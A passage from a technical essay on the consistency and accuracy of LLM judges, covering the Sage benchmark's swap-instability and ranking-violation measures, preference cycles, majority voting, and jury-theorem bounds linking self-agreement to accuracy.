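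Sage comes in two versions with the same questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to a Llama model with a billion parameters. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question. The hard set resembles how judges are used in model training, where developers often compare several answers from one model. Graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare an easy pair and 10.4 minutes to compare a hard one.

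Sage's first measure, intra-pair instability (IPI), is the share of pairs on which a judge's verdicts conflict when the order of the answers is swapped. Its second, total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all the judge's verdicts on a question to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. Suppose two judges each compare three answers in pairs, in both orders, giving six verdicts per judge. Each cell below lists the winner in the original order, then in the reversed order.

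| Pair | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, A | A, A |
| B and C | B, B | B, B |
| A and C | A, C | C, C |
| **IPI** | 1/3 | 0 |
| **TOV** | 1 | 2 |

The first judge contradicts itself on one of the three pairs, A and C. Changing one verdict, so that A beats C in both orders, gives the ranking A, B, C. The second judge's verdicts stay the same when the answers are swapped, but they form a cycle. Breaking the cycle takes two changes, because the verdict on one pair has to be reversed in both orders.

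Feng and colleagues tested 13 judges, whose IPI averaged 15% on the easy set and 41% on the hard set. The table shows six of the judges, including the best and worst on each set. The last column shows the part of TOV that follows directly from IPI.

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, hard | 15 × IPI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% | 4.35 | 4.04 |
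| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% | 7.76 | 6.90 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% | 7.69 | 6.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.87 | 8.60 |

The paper's abstract is misleading about GPT-5. It describes Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as the top performers and says both fail on nearly a quarter of difficult cases. That is right for Gemini, but GPT-5-Chat, the only version of GPT-5 in the results, failed on 44% of hard pairs and came eighth out of 13.

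TOV adds little information to IPI. A valid ranking gives the same result for a pair in either order, so every pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change. Each question has 15 pairs, so TOV must be at least 15 times IPI. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, this minimum accounts for 3.75 of the 4.08 changes. Across all 13 judges, it accounts for 89% to 98% of the changes.

The remainder contains any cycles among pairs that the judge decided consistently. Reversing such a pair takes two changes, so Gemini's remainder of 0.33 allows for at most one reversal in every six questions, or about 1.5% of the pairs it judged consistently. Sage is therefore good evidence that order affects verdicts, but its second measure is not evidence that cycles are common.

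IPI also counts conflicts milder than a reversal. A judge that picks A in one order and calls a tie in the other fails the test, just as if it had switched to B. A judge that called a tie every time would score a perfect zero on both measures, even though Feng and colleagues present them as a guide to accuracy. Sampling noise also contributes to the conflicts because the judges ran at their default temperatures, but probably not much, since IPI hardly changed when the researchers varied the temperature of two Qwen judges from 0.1 to 0.9.

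### Sage's human baseline

Feng and colleagues also gave 50 of the questions to 20 graduate students. The students' IPI was 14.5% on the easy set and 33.2% on the hard set. The researchers concluded that human judgement is too fragile to serve as a gold standard.

The researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that nobody could rely on memory. These figures therefore don't show how often people contradict themselves, since a conflict could arise because the order mattered or because two students had different opinions. On hard pairs, two students agreed 66.8% of the time, close to the 63% and 66% inter-rater agreement that the paper cites for two other datasets. This suggests that much of the conflict was ordinary disagreement. Individual students were probably more consistent than 66.8%, because someone who favours an answer in one order is likely to lean towards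 it in the other.

The baseline also can't establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 25.0%, is more consistent than people. A comparable test would show the answers in one order to Gemini and in the other order to a different model.

The students' TOV on the hard set was 6.52, of which IPI accounts for 4.98. The remaining 1.54 exceeds the remainder for every one of the 13 judges, the largest of which was 0.86. Pooling the verdicts of many people could produce this even if each person were coherent. If one student ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although no student's own ranking does. Condorcet described this effect in the eighteenth century.

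### What made judges more consistent

Among the prompting methods in Sage, a fixed rubric helped most. Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria for a question once, then apply them to every pair of answers. IPI fell by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. They concluded that judges' criteria normally shift from one pair to the next, which they call "situational preference".

The rubric clearly helped, but it seems more likely to have stopped the criteria from depending on which answer the judge read first than to have stopped them from shifting between pairs. If they had been shifting between pairs, fixing them should have reduced contradictions between pairs. Applying the two percentage reductions to a judge with average scores on the hard set lowers IPI from 0.413 to 0.346 and TOV from 6.57 to 5.85, but the part of TOV that IPI doesn't explain rises from about 0.4 to about 0.7.

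Training a model to judge also helped in most cases. Five of six specialised judges had lower IPI on the hard set than the general models they were built from, with reductions of 21% to 35%. The sixth, JudgeLRM-3B, got 10% worse. All six were small models whose consistency was low to begin with. The most consistent of them, Skywork-Critic, failed on 44% of hard pairs, no better than GPT-5-Chat, which had no special training as a judge.

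Panels brought smaller gains. Combining the verdicts of three strong judges lowered IPI relative to the panel's best member, from 7.2% to 6.7% on the easy set and from 25.0% to 24.5% on the hard set. A weaker panel improved from 13.3% to 11.6% on the easy set and from 41.5% to 40.0% on the hard set. Since a panel of three costs about three times as much as one judge, a half-point gain on hard pairs is poor value.

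More reasoning modestly improved results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort. The researchers also tested the effect of written explanations by asking the 13 judges for only a verdict. On the easy set, ten became less consistent. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Qwen3-30B's IPI there rose from 41% to 65% without an explanation, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 47% to 35%. Testing each judge both ways would therefore help decide whether to ask it for an explanation.

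Debate made judges less consistent. Several copies of one model took on different roles, such as critic and scientist, and argued before giving a verdict. Qwen3-4B's IPI rose from 13% to 33% on the easy set and from 39% to 65% on the hard set. Qwen3-30B's IPI on the hard set was 41% when the judge gave an explanation without debate, and 52% with debate. The paper reports this case as the one exception, an improvement from 65% to 52%, but the 65% comes from runs in which the judge gave no explanation.

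### Conflicts between scores and comparisons

Another swap-like test changes the form of the question. A judge can score each answer separately or compare the two directly, and both methods should favour the same answer. In Sage, they often didn't. GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its comparisons on 78% of easy pairs but only 42% of hard ones. Among the 13 judges, that was the best result on hard pairs, and DeepSeek V3's 20% was the worst.

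Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, argue that a judge's scores conflict with its direct comparisons mainly because the scores are too coarse. On a five-point scale, two answers of different quality may both get a 4, although the judge prefers one of them in a direct comparison. The study also counts it as a conflict when the answer with the higher score loses or ties the comparison.

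To reduce conflicts, they have the judge score on a 100-point scale, then take a probability-weighted average of the possible scores, as Girrbach and colleagues did. Conflicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9% with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and from 28.0% to 22.6% with GPT-4o.

A 100-point scale alone may not prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs received identical scores. GPT-5 then directly compared the answers in 3,662 tied pairs where one answer was better according to the study's reference labels. It chose a winner in 97.9% of them and agreed with the labels in 78.5%. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart, even though it had given them the same score.

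### Ties that look like cycles

Wang, Song and their co-workers also measured how often a judge's comparisons violate transitivity. They started with a common procedure of having the judge compare each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict. In a typical violation under this procedure, A tied with B and B tied with C, but the judge preferred A to C. Cycles were a minority of the violations.

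A judge with a transitive ranking of the answers can still produce intransitive results when each pair is judged in both orders and conflicting verdicts are recorded as ties. Suppose a judge adds 2 to its score for whichever answer comes first, and answers A, B and C have qualities of 3, 1.5 and 0. A is only 1.5 better than B, so the judge prefers whichever of the two comes first, and the result is a tie. The same happens with B and C. But A is 3 better than C, so it wins in both orders. An unbiased judge that calls a tie whenever the gap is too small to notice could produce the same results.

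Brocai and Becker looked for genuine cycles separately and found none in any of their six judges on either set of texts. The percentages they report imply that each judge was tested on only about 240 groups of three texts per set, so a cycle rate of up to about 1% could have gone undetected. Inconsistent ties occurred in 4% to 29% of groups and were more common in judges with lower swap consistency (a correlation of 0.93).

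Order matters most on close pairs. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 96% of the school-text pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but on only 66% of the closest quarter. Brocai and Becker argue that these inconsistencies do little harm when ranking texts. In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a label changes its penalty by exactly the gap between the two scores, so a reversal at a gap of 0.1 barely affects the fit, while one at a gap of 3 is strong evidence against the ranking. Their argument is persuasive for rankings of varied material, but less so for training data that consists mainly of close pairs, like those in Sage's hard set.

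*TrustJudge* proposes recovering the preferences hidden in recorded ties by adding up each verdict's probabilities across the two orders and picking the verdict with the largest total. For the judge at the start of this discussion, at a temperature of 1, A's total is about 1.1 (0.92 + 0.18) and B's is about 0.9, so A wins where the usual procedure would often record a tie. The table shows the share of groups of five answers that contained at least one violation.

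| Judge | Conflicting verdicts recorded as ties | Probabilities added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 6.0% |

Part of this improvement comes from breaking ties at all. A judge that never calls a tie can violate transitivity only through a cycle, so even breaking ties at random would remove most violations. The method seems to do better than random tie-breaking, because its verdicts also matched the dataset's labels slightly more often.

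The rates in the table look high partly because a group of five contains ten groups of three, and a violation in any one of them makes the whole group count as a violation. For Llama 3.1 70B, the starting rate was 15.2% for groups of five but 7.2% for groups of four, so rates from studies with different group sizes are not comparable.

### How genuine cycles arise

Other studies do report cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long-form answers, the cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that intransitive preferences are common, particularly among weaker judges. It also cites evidence that such preferences are more frequent when the items are close in quality. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are expected among nearly equal options.

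Random error alone can produce rates like these. Suppose A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C. The Bradley-Terry model gives A a 73% chance of beating B, B a 73% chance of beating C, and A an 88% chance of beating C. With one sampled verdict per pair, the three verdicts will form a cycle about 13% of the time, even though the underlying preferences are transitive. If the three answers were equally good, the verdicts would form a cycle 25% of the time.

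Position bias can also create cycles when each pair appears in only one order. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle if it sees A then B, B then C, and C then A. Brocai and Becker's procedure would have recorded three ties instead, which may be one reason they found no cycles.

A judge could have a more lasting cycle if it switches between several rankings of the answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies Condorcet's reasoning about groups of voters to a single model. Suppose a judge's explanations focus equally often on accuracy, brevity and tone, and these criteria rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B respectively, like the three students in the earlier example. Each explanation is coherent, but the judge's most common verdicts form the same cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

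Repeating each comparison more times would remove a preference cycle caused by random error, and judging each pair in both orders would remove one caused by a constant bias toward one position. Neither would remove a cycle caused by switching criteria between comparisons, but that cycle should disappear if the instructions name a single criterion. Few studies repeat each comparison often enough to run these checks, so published cycle rates include cycles from all three causes in unknown proportions.

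## What self-agreement can prove about accuracy

Measuring self-agreement takes only a second run of the same labeller, while measuring accuracy takes a reference label for every pair. It would therefore save developers a lot of work if high self-agreement showed that a labeller was accurate. The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Each pair has a correct verdict.
2. Repeats are independent, so the first verdict on a pair doesn't affect the second.
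3. On every pair, the labeller is more likely to be right than wrong.

If all three hold, two matching verdicts are more likely to be both right than both wrong, and a labeller that usually repeats its verdicts must usually be right. Condorcet used similar premises in 1785 to prove that a majority of voters is more likely to be right than a single voter. Here, the voters are repeated verdicts from one labeller. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) reviews Condorcet's theorem and its successors.

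### From self-agreement to accuracy

Suppose there are no ties and the labeller is right with probability p on every pair. Two repeats match if both are right or both are wrong, so self-agreement is

S = p² + (1 − p)².

A labeller with p = 0.9 has a self-agreement of 0.82, and one with p = 0.8 has 0.68. Solving for p gives

p = (1 ± √(2S − 1)) / 2.

A self-agreement rate can match two different accuracies because a labeller who is right 10% of the time agrees with itself exactly as often as one who is right 90% of the time. Only the assumption that the labeller is usually right rules out the lower one.

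In practice some pairs are harder than others, so p varies and accuracy is its average. If p never falls below one half, accuracy can't be lower than S. This is because p − [p² + (1 − p)²] equals (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is never negative when p is between one half and 1. There is also an upper limit. For a given accuracy, variation in p can only raise self-agreement, so the most accurate labeller with a given S is one with the same p on every pair. Together,

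S ≤ accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2S − 1)) / 2.

For a self-agreement of S = 0.80, accuracy lies between 0.80 and 0.887. A labeller at the bottom of this range might be certain to get 60% of pairs right and guess on the other 40%. One at the top has an 88.7% chance of being right on each pair.

If p can fall below one half, the upper limit stays the same but the lower limit drops to (1 − √(2S − 1))/2, which is 0.113 for S = 0.80.

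| Self-agreement | Accuracy if p is at least one half on every pair | Accuracy if p can take any value |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% to 72% | 28% to 72% |
| 68% | 68% to 80% | 20% to 80% |
| 80% | 80% to 89% | 11% to 89% |
| 90% | 90% to 95% | 5% to 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% to 100% |

The range in the last column widens as self-agreement rises. Unless we assume that the labeller is usually right on each pair, a more consistent labeller could be better or worse than a less consistent one.

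### A hard case for each premise

The premise that each pair has a correct verdict does not always hold. If one answer to "Compute 1+...+100" gives only the result and the other also shows the working, either verdict is defensible. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of a correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems.

Even factual checks sometimes have no correct verdict. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges decide whether a research report or a coding agent's work met a single stated criterion. The researchers first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information that gave no date. Two groups of people then labelled the rest independently and disagreed on nearly 10%. The researchers settled these disagreements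 by rechecking the evidence.

Memory is the obvious threat to independence. The forgetful rater in an earlier example had a true self-agreement of 70%, which memory raised to 79%. If this rater is usually right on every pair, their accuracy could still be as low as 70%, but the measured self-agreement would imply at least 79%. A service that returns stored replies inflates an AI judge's self-agreement in the same way. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, also warns that repeated calls may not be independent if the server reuses hidden state or one call feeds into another.

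The premise that the labeller is usually right on every pair is the least safe of the three. A judge that always prefers the longer answer has perfect self-agreement. If the longer answer is correct on 70% of pairs, the judge's accuracy is 70%, but it is wrong on the other 30% of pairs in every run. On a batch where the longer answer is correct on only 30% of pairs, its accuracy falls to 30% and its self-agreement is still perfect.

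Applying the premise to a pair picked at random does not solve the problem. This judge does have a 70% chance of being right on such a pair, but the repeats are no longer independent, because both verdicts depend on the same difference in length. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that most jury theorems face this tension between the independence of voters and their competence.

At temperature zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated more than 99.7% of its verdicts in Ayyagari's tests. If all three premises held, it would also have to be right at least 99.7% of the time, which is not believable for open-ended chat prompts.

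Consistent errors are common in practice. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave two models financial exam questions along with altered versions, such as paraphrases and translations. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in more than three-quarters of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Consistency still helped predict accuracy, since about 6% of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. The models were answering exam questions rather than labelling preferences, so these percentages may not apply to judges.

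### What low and high self-agreement prove

If two verdicts on the same pair differ and the pair has a correct verdict, at least one of them is wrong. The error rate is therefore at least (1 − S)/2, where S is the share of repeated verdicts that agree. This holds even if the repeats aren't independent, and however often the labeller is right. For S = 0.80, at least 10% of verdicts are wrong, or at least 11.3% if the repeats are independent. A rater who repeats remembered verdicts will seem more consistent, which can only make the calculated minimum too low.

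This makes it possible to find errors without an answer key. The workers in Abercrombie and colleagues' retest repeated 72.6% of their labels on whether one sentence followed from another. If each item had a correct label, at least 13.7% of their labels were wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* found that reversing the order of the answers changed 32% to 50% of verdicts on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. By the same reasoning, the judges' minimum error rates across the two orders ranged from 16% to 25%.

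High self-agreement doesn't prove that a judge is accurate. A judge that always picks the longer answer would agree with itself on every exact repeat, and so would a judge that is always right. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that without reference labels, even an unlimited number of a judge's scores is not enough, in general, to determine its accuracy.

A judge of unknown accuracy can sometimes still rank chatbots correctly. This works for right-or-wrong scoring if the judge passes correct answers more often than incorrect ones and makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for every chatbot. Suppose a judge passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time gets a pass rate of 60%, and one that is right 50% of the time gets 55%, so they are ranked correctly. But if the second chatbot's long answers lead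 the judge to pass half of its incorrect ones, its pass rate rises to 65% and it wrongly ranks first. With three or more score levels, the correct ranking may be impossible to recover even when the judge treats every chatbot alike.

A developer needs some reference labels to rule out systematic error. Zhang and colleagues recommend using a small labelled sample to estimate how many consistent verdicts are wrong before relying on consistency in a new subject. If the developer suspects a length bias, the sample should include plenty of pairs in which the shorter answer is correct, because a judge biased towards longer answers would look highly accurate on a sample where the longer answer is nearly always better.

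### What majority voting converges on

Whether repeated votes help depends on the same premises. With three votes, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The table lists the probability of a correct majority for 3, 11 and 101 votes.

| Votes | Majority right, p = 0.7 | Majority right, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
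| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | about 2% |

As a labeller votes repeatedly on the same item, the majority converges on the labeller's usual verdict, whether it is right or wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a general limit. When p, the chance that a single vote is right, is above one half, the chance that the majority of n votes is wrong is at most e^(−2n(p − 1/2)²). When p is below one half, the same expression limits the chance that the majority is right. The limit is loose for small n. With p = 0.7 and 11 votes, it guarantees only that the majority is right at least 59% of the time, although the true figure is 92%.

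Adding votes can raise accuracy at first and then lower it, because a batch usually contains both pairs on which a single vote is likely to be right and pairs on which it is likely to be wrong. If p, the chance that a single vote is correct, is 0.7 on 70% of pairs and 0.4 on the rest, majority voting is 61% accurate with one vote, 65% with three and 72% with 11. With more votes, accuracy falls back towards 70% because the majority is almost always wrong on the remaining pairs.

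Peng and colleagues saw this with GPT-OSS-120B, which they asked repeatedly whether a coding agent's work met each criterion. Compared with a single vote, its score rose by 0.6 points with three votes and fell by 3.6 points with nine. From nine runs per criterion, they estimated that the judge was usually wrong on 19.8% of the criteria. On those, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5%, and a majority of seven 2.4%. The figure for nine votes is necessarily zero because they used the same nine runs to identify these criteria. This reuse also exaggerates how steeply the other figures fall. Voting did help the other five judges they tested, which scored between 0.6 and 4.0 points higher with nine votes than with one.

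A developer with some reference labels can check in advance whether voting will help by running the judge twice on each labelled pair. Liu sorts the pairs by whether both verdicts were right, one was, or neither was. Three votes are certain to beat one if pairs with one right verdict are more than twice as common as pairs with none. The following two judges both have a self-agreement of 80%.

| | Both right | One right | Neither right | Accuracy, one vote | Accuracy, three votes |
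|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 85% | 88% to 93% |
| Judge 2 | 65% | 20% | 15% | 75% | 73% to 82% |

Voting must help Judge 1 but could harm Judge 2. The two judges have the same self-agreement because two wrong verdicts count as agreement just as two right ones do.

Nor does the size of a majority show that it is right. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), if every vote has the same chance p of being right, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability

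1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

If p is the chance that a single vote is right, an 8–6 majority is right 84.5% of the time when p = 0.7 but only 15.5% of the time when p = 0.3. At p = 0.3, a unanimous vote is almost certainly wrong. Labellers with p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 produce narrow and unanimous votes equally often, so we can't tell the two apart from how their votes split.

An inconsistent labeller can be the better choice when votes are pooled. A labeller with a 70% chance of being right on every pair agrees with themselves only 58% of the time, but the majority vote across 11 of their labels for a pair is right 92% of the time. The judge that prefers longer answers stays at 70% accuracy however many of its votes are pooled.

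### Judging experts without an answer key

Psychologists faced this problem long before language-model judges existed, because many professionals make decisions that nobody can check. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which 27 doctors estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. A doctor's two estimates for a repeated case differed by more than 10 percentage points 38% of the time. The cases came from real patients, but the researchers couldn't find out what had happened to them, so they could measure little besides consistency.

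Hillel Einhorn's *Expert Judgement: Some Necessary Conditions and an Example* (1974) treated consistency as a necessary condition of expertise. The minimum error rate quantifies this condition. For example, a labeller whose self-agreement is below 90% can't be right 95% of the time. This limit applies to single verdicts, since pooling several verdicts from an inconsistent labeller can produce an accurate one.

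Consistency alone is too easy to achieve, because someone who gives every case the same score is perfectly consistent. Weiss and Shanteau therefore proposed a ratio in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003):

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency.

CWS stands for Cochran, Weiss and Shanteau. For numerical scores, discrimination is the variance of the items' average scores, multiplied by the number of repeats. Inconsistency is the average variance of the repeated scores for each item. In this invented example, two judges each score three answers twice.

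| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 8, 7 | 12.5 | 0.33 | 37.5 |
| Judge 2 | 5, 5 | 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Each judge changed two scores by one point, but only Judge 1 clearly distinguished the answers. The ratio uses the same two kinds of variation as the intraclass correlation and has the same weakness. If Judge 1 had given these scores purely on length, its ratio would still be 37.5. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) acknowledges that an expert who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature can get a high ratio, and calls a high ratio necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

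They also tested the ratio on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did hard sums in their heads, and twelve experienced golfers putted towards a target. People's ranking by the ratio correlated with their ranking by average error at 0.46 in arithmetic and 0.68 in golf. Both figures are imprecise because so few people took part.

Another result from the arithmetic test helps explain the modest 0.46. The researchers also ranked the students by how closely their answers rose and fell with the correct ones, a measure that doesn't penalise someone whose answers are always, say, 10% too high. The ratio had a correlation of 0.86 with this ranking, so it seems to have detected random error well but missed much of the systematic error. This is expected, because the ratio never uses the correct answers.

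Agreement with the group's average answer correlated with accuracy more strongly than the ratio did, at 0.70 in arithmetic and 0.89 in golf. The researchers caution that people can also agree on poor answers. Mental arithmetic and putting suit this measure because everyone is aiming at the same target and individual errors largely cancel out. Judges that share a bias towards long answers would agree with one another even when that bias led them to the wrong choice.

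The ratio did worse in a study of pilots. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The pilots discriminated most between scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent, and the three groups' ratios didn't differ significantly. The researchers suspected that people were remembering their earlier ratings, so in a second study they added a task designed to interfere with memory. This time the ratio was related to flight experience, but the study included only qualified pilots, so it doesn't show that the revised test would distinguish pilots from geography students.

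Other researchers think experts must be checked against the facts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, work with 49 studies of expert panels. They point out that combining experts' opinions without regard to past performance assumes that differences in performance are just luck. For preference labels, low self-agreement is an easily measured reason to reject a labeller for work that needs accurate single verdicts, but accepting one requires some pairs with known answers.

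### When the label records a taste

Many preference labels have no correct answer. The rater who preferred the short necklace answer on Monday and the long one on Friday may have reported both preferences accurately, so low self-agreement in such cases doesn't prove that the rater made an error.

The mathematics still applies if accuracy is measured against the rater's own usual verdict. With two possible verdicts, a rater gives their usual verdict at least half the time by definition, so the most problematic premise is now always true. Self-agreement of 80% means that a single label matches the rater's usual preference 80% to 89% of the time. For the chatbot users who repeated 68% of their verdicts after three days, the range is 68% to about 81%, allowing for ties. Memory may have inflated the 68%, in which case the true range is lower. The result is useful to developers who want to know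 how well one label captures what a person likes.

A rater's usual verdict doesn't always reflect a settled preference, though. A rater with no opinion can still pick one answer slightly more often, and a preference formed on the spot may depend on how the question is worded. Someone who skims might pick the longer of two answers about a necklace every time, yet prefer the shorter one after reading both carefully. If the developer wants the considered preference, the skimmer's choice is a systematic error, and repeating the same comparison under the same hurried conditions won't reveal it.

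A judge that labels pairs on behalf of users, however, can be wrong even if neither necklace answer is better in itself, because most users may still prefer one of them. If 73% of users prefer the short answer, a judge that always picks the long one is consistently wrong about what most users prefer. A human rater who always picks the long one isn't wrong, because they are reporting their own preference, which they share with the other 27%.

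## Tests of whether consistent judges are accurate

In theory, a judge that repeats 80% of its labels could be right on anywhere from 11% to 89% of pairs. Studies of real judges narrow this range, but they mix two questions. The first is whether more consistent judges are also more accurate, which matters to a developer choosing between judges. The second is whether the labels a judge repeats are more accurate than the ones it changes, which matters to a developer who already has a judge.

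In this invented example, two judges label 100 pairs many times. A judge always gives the same verdict on stable pairs but is equally likely to pick either answer on unstable ones, so it is right half the time on those.

| | Stable pairs | Accuracy on stable pairs | Unstable pairs | Accuracy on unstable pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 90 | 70% | 10 | 50% | 68% |
| Judge 2 | 60 | 90% | 40 | 50% | 74% |

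Judge 1 is more consistent but less accurate, so a developer who chose by consistency would pick the wrong judge. But both judges are more accurate on their stable pairs, so consistency is still a sensible guide to which of their labels to trust.

### Are more consistent judges more accurate?

The best evidence that consistent judges are accurate comes from Sage, the test of swap consistency. Feng and colleagues compared the 13 judges' scores on Sage with their error rates on two sets of answer pairs with reference labels. One was the adversarial part of LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The other was RewardBench 2, which supplies reference labels for 599 of Sage's own questions. The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when the rankings are identical.

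| Sage measure | Error rate on LLMBar | Error rate on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with conflicting verdicts after a swap (IPI) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Changes needed to fit a single ranking (TOV) | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The two rows are nearly the same because TOV consists almost entirely of swap conflicts, so the table contains two findings rather than four. Both correlations are high, but with only 13 judges, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.94.

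Feng and colleagues argue that the link between consistency and accuracy is partly logical. If each question has a correct ranking of the answers, a judge has made at least as many errors as the smallest number of changes that would make its verdicts fit some ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 30 verdicts per question on the hard set, and an average of 4.08 had to change, so at least 13.6% of its verdicts were wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, the minimum is 29.6%. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer fits a ranking perfectly, so its minimum error rate is zero however often it is wrong. The minimum alone can't explain correlations as high as these.

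General capability is a more likely explanation. Stronger models probably notice more of the differences between answers and are less affected by the order of the answers. If capability had a correlation of 0.9 with both consistency and accuracy, those two would have a correlation of about 0.81 with each other even if neither affected the other.

A developer choosing between a weak model and a strong one may not care why consistency correlates with accuracy. The reason matters more when the candidates are about equally capable, because the correlation would mostly disappear if it came from differences in capability. It also matters to anyone who trains a judge to be consistent, since the training could raise the judge's Sage score without improving its judgement.

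Capability doesn't fully determine consistency. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had fewer swap conflicts than GPT-5-Chat on both the easy and the hard set. Comparing accuracy within pairs like this, where the weaker model is more consistent, would be a better test of whether consistency predicts accuracy apart from capability than a correlation across models of very different strength.

### Exact repeats predict accuracy less well than swaps

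Sage didn't measure exact repeats. Norman and colleagues measured both exact repeats and swaps, and their results suggest that the distinction matters. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench (an earlier version of RewardBench 2). On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B was both the most consistent judge on exact repeats and the most biased by position. On JudgeBench, it again had the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.979, but its kappa with the reference labels was only 0.289, the third lowest of the 21. It agreed with 64.5% of those labels, where guessing would give 50%.

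Results from one judge can't show whether consistent judges tend to be accurate, but the paper's appendix lists results for all 17 judges that the researchers ran repeatedly. The table gives the correlations across those judges, calculated from the published figures.

| Correlation with kappa | JudgeBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Test-retest reliability, without Qwen 3 8B | 0.60 | 0.36 |
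| Swap consistency | 0.89 | 0.74 |

Accuracy correlates strongly with swap consistency, as it did in Sage, but only weakly with test-retest reliability. The weaker correlation depends heavily on whether Qwen 3 8B is included. With 17 judges, its value of 0.32 is compatible with anything from a slight negative relation to a strong positive one.

The test settings probably weakened the relation between consistency and accuracy. All the judges ran at temperature zero, where even a judge with only a slight preference usually repeats its choice, and the researchers switched off or limited built-in reasoning in most of the models that have it. As a result, every judge's reliability on JudgeBench was between 0.84 and 0.98, which leaves little variation to correlate with accuracy. Self-agreement might predict accuracy better if measured at a higher temperature or with reasoning on.

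Part of the link between swap consistency and accuracy on JudgeBench is simple arithmetic, because a judge that changes its verdict with the order must be wrong in one of the two orders. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs, which accounts for about 18 points of its 35.5% error rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation accounts for 1 point of a 4.4% error rate. So of the 31 points separating the two judges, about 17 come directly from verdicts that depended on the order. (This ignores ties and assumes that the error rates are the same in both orders.)

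The other 14 points are more informative because they don't follow from the arithmetic. On pairs where the order made no difference, Claude Opus 4.6 was correct about 97% of the time and Qwen 3 8B about 73%. The more swap-consistent judge was also more accurate on the pairs where neither judge's verdict changed with the order.

The JudgeBench column deserves more weight than the MT-Bench one, because MT-Bench kappas depend a lot on ties. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the 84.9% agreement excludes pairs that people called ties, but the kappa of 0.511 probably includes them, because if both covered the same pairs, chance agreement would have to be 69%, about twice the rate if the three verdicts were equally common.

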